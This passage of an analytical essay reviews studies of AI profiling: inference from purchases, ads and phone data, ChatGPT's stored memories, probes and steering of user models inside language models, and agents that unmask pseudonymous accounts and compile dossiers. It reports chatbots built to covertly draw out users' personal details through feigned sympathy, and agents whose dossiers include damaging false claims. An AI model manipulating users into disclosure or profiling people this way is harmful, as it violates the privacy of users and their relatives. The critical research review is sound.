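By design, the system infers attributes from base rates. It cannot tell two customers apart if they pay the same companies, and the average customer has only about five transactions in six months, which means many profiles must be based on one or two payments. Mitsuhashi and colleagues report the system's cost and coverage at the bank, but tested its accuracy only on the Amazon data. In that test, profiles built this way predicted ten health, lifestyle and life-event attributes as well as the full histories did, with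 an average AUC of 0.61 for both.

### Advertisements and movements

Advertisements also carry information about the people who see them, because platforms choose who sees each one. *When Ads Become Profiles* tested how well a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could infer personal attributes from over 435,000 Facebook advertisements shown to 891 Australians. The model summarised each browsing session and then combined the summaries into a profile. It got gender right for 74.9% of users, preferred party for 39.9% and income for 9.1%. The income result was about the same as always naming the most common bracket in the national census.

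The volunteers were quite unlike the Australian population, which weakens the census comparisons that the study describes as strong baselines. Always guessing the census's majority gender was right for only 36.5% of the volunteers, so always guessing the other gender would have been right for 63.5%. The model made only about a third fewer errors than that. Always naming the nation's most popular party was right for just 3.1% of the volunteers, which makes it a very weak baseline for the model's 39.9%.

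A comparison with people provides better evidence. Six annotators looked at the advertisements from 100 sessions and guessed gender correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5 and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On education, the annotators scored 33.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51%. The annotators and models worked from the same advertisements, although the annotators saw the original images and the models read text descriptions of them.

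Language models can analyse movement records in a similar way once software has converted the records to text. *HiCoTraj* (2025) turns a person's coordinates and timestamps into a weekly diary of activities. A language model then extracts facts from the diary, looks for patterns in behaviour and infers demographic attributes, without labelled examples.

### What an app can learn from a phone

A phone holds several of these records at once. Radway and colleagues, a team led from Harvard, built an app called Priva-See to test what an ordinary app could infer after a user grants it the usual permissions. They recruited 465 American adults online and paid them $15 each. The app collected contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location and ten photos selected as likely to be revealing. It used language models to draft inferences from each type of data, then selected the five that seemed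 most sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants rated each selected inference.

| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Calendars were among the best sources. Inferences that drew on calendar entries or reminders were accurate 59.3% of the time. The system used one participant's notes about taking the drug Concerta to correctly infer that they had ADHD. It also found therapy appointments, a court date and an application for food benefits. Some correct inferences had weaker evidence behind them, such as when the system labelled one participant a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in the area belong to it.

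Wrong guesses about income were the most common error, making up a third of the inaccuracies. The system often inferred that someone in a prosperous neighbourhood was prosperous too. It may have made this mistake unusually often because 28.7% of the participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans. In 18.7% of the inaccuracies the timing was wrong, for example because the participant had since left an organisation. Another 11.9% were true of somebody else. For example, the system inferred from a photo of a participant's daughter with a horse that the participant rode.

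The app also revealed information about people who had never installed it. About a tenth of the inferences concerned a relative or a relationship, and nearly a quarter were about "you or someone close to you". A calendar entry for an ultrasound revealed that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant, and other entries suggested that a relative had cancer. One participant objected to an inference about addiction recovery because it could reveal which of their acquaintances were in recovery.

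The 48.8% figure measures precision and doesn't account for sensitive facts the system missed. It also covers statements of very different difficulty. Reading an insurance policy number off a photographed card is hardly an inference, and a claim about "you or someone close to you" is much easier to get right than one about you alone. Radway and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier finding that major data brokers, whose profiles advertisers have long bought, were right about gender and age group only 24.4% of the time. But the brokers had to put people into fixed groups, while Priva-See could choose its five most promising guesses about each person.

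Radway and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they used open models, little data and under three minutes of processing per person. A company with months of photos and location history could surely infer more, though its guesses might be no more accurate on average if it also attempted more difficult questions.

Participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Even so, the study made them less willing to share their data, especially photos, with apps. About half of the eligible people had declined to take part, and they may well have had more information they wanted to keep private.

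### Habits and intentions

A habit is something a person does repeatedly, and an intention is a plan to do something they may never have done before. A model that estimates the probability of a person's next action from their past actions may be predicting either one, but habits are far easier to predict. If someone buys coffee on 18 of every 20 working days, a model that predicts coffee every working day will be right 90% of the time, and so will a rule that repeats whatever the person usually does.

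Companies can easily test predictions of habits, because the next day's records show what each customer did. But published tests tend to over-represent people with regular records. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) started with about 4.2 million devices in Shenzhen, China. It kept the 16% that had enough data on at least six days out of seven and complete information about their owners, and it excluded food couriers and taxi drivers, whose next stop depends on their customers.

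The New York Times describes research from the 1980s that found people mostly buy household goods without thinking, but are more likely to switch brands after they marry, move or divorce. After such an event, a customer's past purchases predict the next one less well, so the retailer needs signs of the event itself.

Take an invented shop with 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 will buy a pram in the next three months, a base rate of 1%. Suppose that 30% of these future buyers have recently started buying both unscented lotion and mineral supplements, compared with 1% of everyone else. That makes 300 future buyers and 990 other customers, so

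$$P(\text{pram} \mid \text{lotion and supplements}) = \frac{300}{300 + 990} \approx 23\%$$

Customers who make the two purchases are 23 times as likely to buy a pram, which justifies sending them a coupon. But more than three quarters of the customers on the list will not buy one, and the list misses 700 of the 1,000 customers who will. Some of those who don't buy a pram may be pregnant and shop elsewhere, since the shop's records show only what people buy there. To measure how much the coupons increase pram purchases, the shop could withhold them from a random half of the list. If 23% of that half buy a pram and 30% of the other half do, the coupons raised the purchase rate by about seven percentage points.

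In the 2000s, Target built a system to predict which shoppers were pregnant. The New York Times reported that Andrew Pole, a statistician at the company, began with its baby registry, where women had given their due dates. He studied how their shopping changed during pregnancy and found about 25 products that he could use together to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score and an estimated due date. Applying the score to Target's regular female shoppers produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant. Pole himself had described the project at an industry conference in 2010, so there is little doubt that it existed.

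The famous part of the story is much less certain. According to the article, a man complained to a Target store near Minneapolis that his daughter, who was still at school, was receiving coupons for baby clothes, and later apologised because she turned out to be pregnant. The source was an employee who took part in the conversation. The article does not establish that Pole's model had selected the girl. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant* (2020) points out that coupons sent at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers. The often-quoted 87% chance of pregnancy comes from an employee's example about a fictional shopper. Target told the newspaper that almost all of the newspaper's statements contained inaccuracies, but would not say which.

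Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to the conference, also doubts the link between the model and the girl. He notes that Target hid its baby advertisements among unrelated ones, so a mailing based on the model should not have alarmed her father (Piatetsky, 2014, *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*). This argument holds only if the mailing was sent after Target began hiding the advertisements, which it did after some women reacted badly in tests. The statistician Kaiser Fung offers another explanation for the mixed coupons, which is that Target knew many of the women on its list weren't pregnant.

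Target never published the model's precision or recall. Target also trained it on data from women who had openly registered a pregnancy, and a teenager hiding hers may shop differently.

The Amazon data make it more plausible that such a model could work. Given the full purchase histories, the language model tested by Mitsuhashi and colleagues had an AUC of 0.82 for identifying customers who had become pregnant and 0.79 for those who had had a child. But the survey asked about changes in 2021, while the purchases ran from 2018 to 2022, so the data could include nappies bought after a birth. Target wanted to find women in their second trimester, before they had bought most baby products. Even with the later purchases, the model was barely better than chance at identifying who had moved house, with an AUC of 0.54, and no better than chance for divorce and job loss.

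## Chatbots that build profiles of their own users

Target had to infer a pregnancy from purchases of lotion and supplements, but a pregnant chatbot user may reveal hers by asking which foods are safe. A chatbot can save such details for later conversations. Even if it saves nothing, its neural network may form a model of the user while processing the conversation. A chatbot's operator can also instruct it to get users to reveal personal information.

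### How ChatGPT saves memories

OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in April 2024. When the language model identifies something worth keeping during a conversation, it writes a short note and sends it to a storage tool called "bio". ChatGPT can then use the note in later conversations.

ChatGPT's memory tool left a record in the files that users can download. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such files from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to research. The files contained 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the users. Only 84 of the memories (4%) came from messages that included a request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked.

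A search for set phrases can miss requests that are worded differently or written in another language, but this probably made little difference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) searched for phrases in four languages, allowed for misspellings, and still found that 95% of its 7,051 memories were unprompted. The memories came from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

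According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could save useful details without being asked but had been trained not to do this with sensitive ones. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the memories by the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of them and "special category" data, such as health or religion, in 7%. About a third of the participants had health information in their saved memories. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The 28% is also probably too low, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which could cover nearly everything saved under a user's account.

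GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. One recorded that the user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. But nearly three quarters of these memories recorded a "desire", which includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% (about 7% of all memories) recorded an emotion.

### From a request to a stored fact

One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." This is a reasonable guess, but the participant could have been making a playlist for somebody else. The note doesn't include the request or mark the preference as a guess, so ChatGPT may later treat it as something the user said.

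To find out how common such guesses are, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from what the user had written.

| GPT-4o's rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported (such as the Nirvana note) | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Some of the unsupported memories probably came from files, such as a CV, that the user had uploaded but GPT-4o could not access. On the other hand, GPT-4o's input included earlier memories about the user, so one mistaken memory could count as support for the next. This probably had little effect, since the average rating fell only from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5 when the input was just the conversation.

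Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear in the conversation or in earlier memories, and common words will appear in almost any long conversation. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. The ratings in the table are better evidence, and they suggest that most memories summarize what people said, while perhaps one in five goes beyond it.

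Zaman and Hoque argue that memory makes health disclosures more dangerous by turning passing symptoms into lasting traits. They classify 41% of the memories as health disclosures, but most of these only record facts such as age, sex or occupation, and many others concern diet or exercise. Symptoms, stigmatised conditions, medical identifiers and the names of clinics or doctors make up about 7% of all memories. They rate about 3.6% of memories as high or extreme risk, almost the same share as for whole conversations. The memories therefore don't seem more sensitive than the chats they came from, though a list of short notes is much quicker to read than years of chats.

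### Memory since 2025

Both studies cover only these individual notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which reads a user's past chats and compiles its own account of the person. A much more capable version followed in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the older notes relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something, and soon went out of date. In the donated histories, users rarely gave such instructions. The new system can revise what it has stored, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one.

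ChatGPT now shows users a summary of what it remembers instead of a list of notes, and they can correct the summary. They can also see some of the sources behind a personalised answer. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, says these can include past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The page also says that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can use, and that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

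Some users preferred the list, including one who wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that they had used it as a "lightweight configuration layer" for ChatGPT. Users can switch back where the option is available. The change affects researchers more, because the files users download no longer seem to contain memory entries, as Zaman and Hoque found. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily repeat the two studies on the new system, so it is unclear how often its summaries go beyond what people said.

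### Reading the user model inside a network

A chatbot with no stored memory can still adapt its answers to the person it seems to be talking to. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small statistical model that uses these activations to estimate the probability that the user belongs to a category such as "college-educated". It is the same logistic regression that researchers use on Facebook likes.

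In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class. The probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the conversations not used in training.

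Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same attributes without a language model, from counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the network keeps track of who the user is.

| Attribute | Probe of the network | Word and letter counts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
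| Social class | 97% | 96% |

The role-played users made their attributes obvious, so even a crude method could find them. The counts also reflected the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained on conversations written by one model and tested on those written by another, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Garg points out that Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model, but the probes' accuracy can't establish that it does.

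### Changing the user model

Better evidence comes from changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. Chen and colleagues took a direction $v$ associated with an attribute, such as high social class, and added a multiple $N$ of it to the activations $x$ while the model wrote its answer:

$$x' = x + Nv$$

For 30 questions per attribute, they pushed the activations toward opposite extremes, such as "older adult" and "adolescent", to produce a pair of answers. They then had GPT-4 identify which answer was meant for which kind of user. It was right for 93% to 100% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

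Some of the changes were harmful. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to "low", it said there were no direct flights. A poorer traveller might well want cheaper options, but this answer misinformed them about which flights existed. The experiment shows that such assumptions can affect answers, but not how much they do so in ordinary conversations, where nobody pushes the activations to an extreme.

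Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' guesses during a chat and let users change them. They tested it with 19 people, and after six turns the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Always answering "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right about 86% of the time, because all the participants had degrees, 11 were women and nearly all were under 35, while the "adult" category ran from 18 to 64. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%), though with so few people this could be chance.

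Later work suggests one reason the probes did worse with real people. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three newer open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers had each model read tens of thousands of conversations and prompts, many of them from real chats, and answer multiple-choice questions about the user. Nobody knew the right answers for these users, so the researchers used the model's own answers as the target. This measured what the model assumed about a user, whether or not it was true.

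They then compressed the activations into 128 numbers and fed these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy answered questions about the user similarly to the first. Probes that read the 128 numbers recovered the model's assumptions about the user with an F1 score of 0.66 to 0.68. Probes trained on prompts that spelled out the user's attributes scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the same ordinary conversations, where the cues are subtler.

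Editing the 128 numbers also changed the models' assumptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it switched the chosen attribute to the intended value 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. But it also changed the model's answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Edits altered recommendations and stories too, and changing the user's assumed intent affected how often the model refused harmful requests. Averaged over all conversations, the three models' assumed user was a middle-income European man with no strong politics, although most of these assumptions were weak.

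Two other 2026 papers also looked for personal attributes inside language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced individual units that help a model infer that a user is male from his taste for heavy weightlifting. *The Amplifying Mirror* found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. Moving the model's activations along this direction reversed its stance on some political questions. This second result is weaker evidence that the model profiles its user, because the direction came from politicians' writing and may represent the partisan tone of a text more than a guess about the user.

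All these models are open and fairly small. Outsiders can't run the same tests on ChatGPT or Claude, because they have no access to the activations.

### Chatbots that seek out personal facts

In their 2023 study, Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that steered the conversation to draw out personal information, rather than relying on what the user happened to mention. They had GPT-4 act as a friendly companion while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and where they lived. GPT-4 also played the users, based on 20 invented profiles, with instructions not to reveal these facts.

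Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. It got 60.3% of locations, 49.6% of ages and 67.9% of sexes right. The result for sex is modest, since chance alone would give about half. The result for location is more striking, because there are so many possible places. But the conversations used only 20 profiles, so they are far from 224 independent tests. Staab and colleagues also did not run an ordinary chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear how much the steering helped. Simulated users may also reveal more or less than real people would. The researchers used them because deceiving real people in this way would raise serious ethical concerns.

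Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) later ran a trial with 502 real people, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They obtained ethical approval, kept the conversations on university computers, and told participants the full purpose afterwards so they could withdraw. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chatbot or one that sought personal facts in one of three ways: by asking openly, by helping first and then asking, or by offering sympathy and stories about other people.

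All three chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary chatbot, which seldom asked for any. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed something. In a separate comparison, only 24% disclosed anything on a form that offered a more personalised chat in return. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health and income.

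Much of this simply shows that people answer questions. The sympathetic chatbot is more worrying because, although it collected less than the two blunter chatbots, participants trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to report giving it false information. The blunter chatbots made people suspicious. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, and 33 of them had talked to one of those two. The blunter chatbots' larger totals therefore include more lies, so counting disclosures alone understates how well the sympathetic approach worked.

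The trial measured what people said, while Staab and colleagues measured what a chatbot could infer. A real system could both ask an innocent question about someone's commute and infer their town from the answer.

### Convenience and control

Personalisation has benefits. Vegetarians who want recipes shouldn't have to mention their diet every time, and in one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT remembers which underwater camera and flashes the user owns and recommends a compatible flash trigger. According to OpenAI figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, its adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests measure how well ChatGPT uses what it should remember, not how often it remembers something false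 or something the user would rather it forgot.

Many of these benefits come from facts that users state themselves, such as a diet or the camera they own. A chatbot could ask before saving them, but this would interrupt people often. Guesses about gender or class are harder to justify, but users don't always object to them. One man in the study by Chen and colleagues was annoyed that the chatbot suggested dresses, and would have welcomed a stereotypical answer based on his actual gender. A woman was sad to find that she got better answers after setting her gender to male. Participants rated their wish to see the user model, and their wish to change it, at about 6 out of 7. Most were students or researchers, though, and may be unusually interested in how chatbots work.

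ChatGPT's controls fall well short of this. Its memory summary shows some of what it has stored, but not what the network infers as it processes text. According to OpenAI's help page, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a fact up but does not delete the source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, and every chat, file or connected app that contains it. If a user turns memory off, keeps their old chats and later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may relearn the same things from those chats.

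## AI agents that search the web and link accounts

A chatbot learns about its user from what that person types, uploads or connects to it. An agent with web search can also look for traces elsewhere, including ones that the person has forgotten or that somebody else posted. It can also check its guesses. A model that has only the invented forum post about night shifts and trams can narrow the location only to "a town that has just restored its trams", but an agent can find out which towns those are and see whether the writer's other posts fit one of them.

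Agents gain the most from linking accounts. Once an agent has matched a pseudonymous forum user to a named professional, it combines the facts from both accounts, and any mistakes, into a single profile. Suppose an agent infers attributes with 85% accuracy and there is a 90% chance that it linked the right two accounts. An attribute it infers from the second account then has about a 77% chance (0.9 × 0.85) of being a correct inference about the right person. If the link is wrong, everything from that account describes someone else, but the details may still look convincing because they agree with one another.

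AutoProfiler, the system in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, automatically builds a profile from a user's posts but does not link it to a named person. It uses four agents, including a strategist that directs the others as they retrieve posts, infer attributes and refine earlier guesses. The agents go through the user's history in batches, and a summariser resolves contradictions, such as two different home towns. AutoProfiler's developers tested it on two real datasets and one synthetic dataset. It worked over 120 times as fast as human profilers, at a fiftieth of the cost, and Lermen and colleagues put its accuracy at 85% to 92%. They also point out that the developers searched LinkedIn by hand to see whether the profiles led to real people, and otherwise measured how many people would share a profile. Neither method measures how often an automated system would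 name the right person.

### Naming the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues automated that step too. In their first experiment, a language model summarised a person's posts without direct identifiers. An agent with web search then either named someone or gave no answer. The researchers did not remove identifiers for the last group in the table, because the transcripts contained no usernames.

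| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users who wanted a CV review | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed about AI | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers, and these 338 users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The people who wanted a CV review had also linked to theirs, but the agent found far fewer of them. Lermen and colleagues think this is because many of them wrote about general software questions and never mentioned an employer or project that would identify them.

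The scientists are the only people in the table whose identities were really hidden. Anthropic interviewed 125 scientists about how they use AI and published partly redacted transcripts. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of the 33 who talked about their past research. They had no record of who the scientists were, so they checked the eleven identities the agent suggested against the transcripts, and two didn't fit. The other nine are plausible but unconfirmed.

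Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had earlier identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same transcripts. Lermen and colleagues describe their nine matches as 50% more than Li's, but they also tried more people, and their success rate was almost the same (27%, compared with Li's 25%). Scientists are probably easier to find than most people, since they publish papers about the projects they describe.

### Matching accounts in bulk

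An agent that searches the open web relies on search engines that outsiders can't inspect, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the language model. For their main tests, Lermen and colleagues therefore replaced the web with a fixed pool of candidate profiles. The system receives one profile and either picks the candidate it rates most likely to be the same person or gives no answer.

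In the first step, feature extraction, a language model reads each person's posts and writes a short summary of details that might help identify them, such as their city, profession and hobbies. Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and searches the pool for the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This takes little enough computation to run on tens of thousands of people, but the right person is often near the top of the list rather than first. In one test, the right candidate came first for about 60% of queries and was among the first 15 for just over 80%.

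A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the query and chooses the best match. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checks the choice. The system ranks its matches by confidence and reports only those above a threshold, which the researchers set to give 90% or 99% precision. It cannot identify anyone left off the shortlist, so if the shortlist includes the right person for 80% of queries, recall cannot exceed 80%.

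Lermen and colleagues built three datasets in which they knew the right matches.

| Profiles to match | Queries | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile and Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| One Reddit user, before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| One Reddit user, in a large film forum and in smaller ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

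They report up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with nearly zero for the best method without language models. That method adapts the attack on Netflix's film ratings. It gives each person a fixed list of attributes and counts the ones two people share, giving rare ones more weight. Its recall at 90% precision was 0.1% on the LinkedIn test and 0.4% on the Reddit test with the one-year gap. It needs data sorted into neat categories, and much of what identifies people in ordinary posts doesn't fit into any.

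The film test is the hardest because the profiles contain only opinions about films. For nearly half of the users, the two halves of their history had only one film in common, and the system found 3.1% of these users at 90% precision. Among the 241 users with ten or more films in common, it found 48.1%. Opinions about films can therefore be enough to identify someone who discusses many of them, even if they never mention where they live or what they do.

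Most of the improvement on the LinkedIn test came from having a language model compare the candidates. With the embedding search alone, recall was 26.3% at 90% precision and 4.4% at 99%. The full method reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision, but a few confident mistakes can change that figure substantially, because it represents 445 correct matches and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones. In a separate analysis of pool sizes, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same pool and precision.

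The language models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts during training. Lermen and colleagues reply that recall rose when the model reasoned more, which memorization alone would not explain. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much memorization contributed.

### Larger crowds and people with no match

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the query by chance. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes, always at 90% precision.

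| Candidates | Full method | Embedding search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

The extrapolations come from a straight line fitted to the measured results,

$$\text{recall (\%)} = 98.35 - 8.88 \log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates. Every tenfold increase in the pool costs the full method about nine percentage points. The line fits well up to 89,000, but 100 million is more than a thousand times as many, and nobody has tested whether the pattern continues that far. For the Reddit users with the one-year gap, a similar line through only three pool sizes gives about 35% at one million, and Lermen and colleagues warn that this figure has a large margin of error.

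Every query in these tests had a match somewhere in the pool. Outside a test, many don't, because plenty of forum users have no LinkedIn profile. If $\pi$ is the share of queries that have a match, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1 - \pi) F}$$

Here $R$ is recall, $W$ is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong candidate, and $F$ is the share of people without a match for whom it picks anyone. As matches become rarer, $F$ has the largest effect on the result, as false positives do when testing for a rare illness.

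To estimate $F$, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They concluded that even if only one query in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Five thousand people are too few to support this. With $\pi$ = 0.0001 and $R$ = 0.09, a precision of 90% requires $F$ to be at most about one in a million. A single false match among the 5,000 would put $F$ at 200 times that limit. Even with no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would lower precision to about 1.5%. The system may well perform as they say, but testing this would require millions of unmatched people.

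They make a better argument about people who are careful online. They concede that their recall figures are probably too high for careful people, partly because the two halves of one person's Reddit history are more alike than a main account and a secret one. But they see no reason why the system should make more wrong guesses about these people. Even if they are right, precision would fall. On the LinkedIn test, the system was right about 54% of the queries and wrong about 6%. If it were right about only 10% of careful users and still wrong about 6%, its precision would be 62%. An attacker could raise the threshold to compensate, but would then find even fewer people.

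### Seven volunteers and three investigators

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a named person and writes a dossier on them, which could be the next step after linking an account to a name. The agent uses only sources that anyone can query, but these contain much more than what people choose to post. Antipov's (2026) Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, mentions commercial databases and services that search data from past leaks, so some of this material is publicly available only because somebody stole it.

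The researchers hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent received the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as their families, their relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

| | Average cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly |
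|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours each | $284 | 55% |
| Agent | $16 | 55% |
| Agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about an eighteenth of the cost and answered 15 questions that none of them had answered. There were between 12 and 13 questions per volunteer. The agent's first 55% cost roughly $2.30 per correct answer and the next 23% cost about $19 each, while the investigators averaged about $41.

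The contest probably understates what a good investigator can do. As Antipov notes, the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use sources that aren't online. They also stopped after about four hours, so we can't know whether another day's work would have brought them to 78% as well. These limits matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to hire an investigator, but less for mass profiling, because nobody could afford to send investigators to interview the neighbours of thousands of ordinary people.

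The sample of seven volunteers is also very small. Questions about the same person tend to succeed or fail together, since both the agent and the investigators will fail most questions about someone with hardly any online presence. The 88 questions therefore provide far less evidence than 88 independent tests would. The saving could be quite different for another seven people, but the agent would still have been about six times cheaper if the investigators had charged a third as much.

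The score counts only correct answers. A wrong answer therefore gets the same score as no answer, even though a wrong answer about someone's partner or home could do real harm.

### What the dossiers got right and wrong

Paleka and colleagues also had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at around $100 per dossier. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs. The 89 volunteers who read theirs to the end and answered a questionnaire rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate.

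This estimate is weaker evidence than the contest, because most people have never carried out an investigation and a fact seems harder to find when the reader doesn't know how the agent found it. The volunteers' surprise is still informative, because they knew what they had tried to keep private. About 80% thought at least one of the facts the agent found would be extremely difficult to find, and the median volunteer counted 11 surprises.

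One dossier dated a volunteer's current relationship to about 2017 and a previous one to between 2017 and 2019. Either date would be harmless alone, but together they revealed an affair. The volunteer confirmed it and had thought it was "well hidden". Another dossier contained a home address that the volunteer believed was not "recorded anywhere on the internet". The agent also identified a volunteer's father, although neither had ever mentioned the other in public, and found that another volunteer's father had disappeared, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

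European law has a counterpart to the American ruling on practical obscurity. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, even though the notice was public.

The dossiers also contained mistakes. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, 97% of the volunteers found at least one. In one case the agent found a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat and identified the cat as the volunteer's sister. In another it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could end a career.

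It may seem odd that nearly every dossier had errors and yet earned a high rating. The explanation is length. A closer check of 20 dossiers, which Antipov reports, found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were uncertain. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, a dossier needs only 115 claims for the chance of at least one error to reach 97%:

$$1 - 0.97^{115} \approx 0.97$$

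Volunteers judged 13% of the false statements they assessed to be potentially very harmful. If 3% of the claims in a 200-claim dossier were false, it would contain six false claims, and about half of such dossiers would contain at least one that could do serious damage. A document of 12,800 words could easily make more than 200 claims. A reader who doesn't know the person it describes can't easily tell which claims are false, and the accurate details around them make them more believable.

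There is little to compare the 3% with. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigations using openly available sources, found no shared public benchmark for such agents. Only one system in the survey had a measured rate of made-up claims across the whole process, and the rate was 4% under favourable conditions.

### Volunteers, relatives and the cost of scale

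People who let researchers investigate them are unlikely to be typical. Those with the most to hide have good reason to stay away, and some who took part may have an unusually large online presence, which gives an agent more to find. About a third of those with dossiers did not complete the questionnaire, and they may have found their dossiers dull or deeply upsetting. The results are good evidence that an agent can do this to many people, but they don't establish how much of the general population it would work on.

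The volunteers gave consent, as an ethics review required, but only for themselves. Their dossiers also included information about missing fathers, former partners and, in one case, a relative in a psychiatric institution. Someone who posts nothing can still appear in a dossier because a sibling or an old friend posts a lot. Phone data raise the same problem, but an agent can follow connections between people across many sites.

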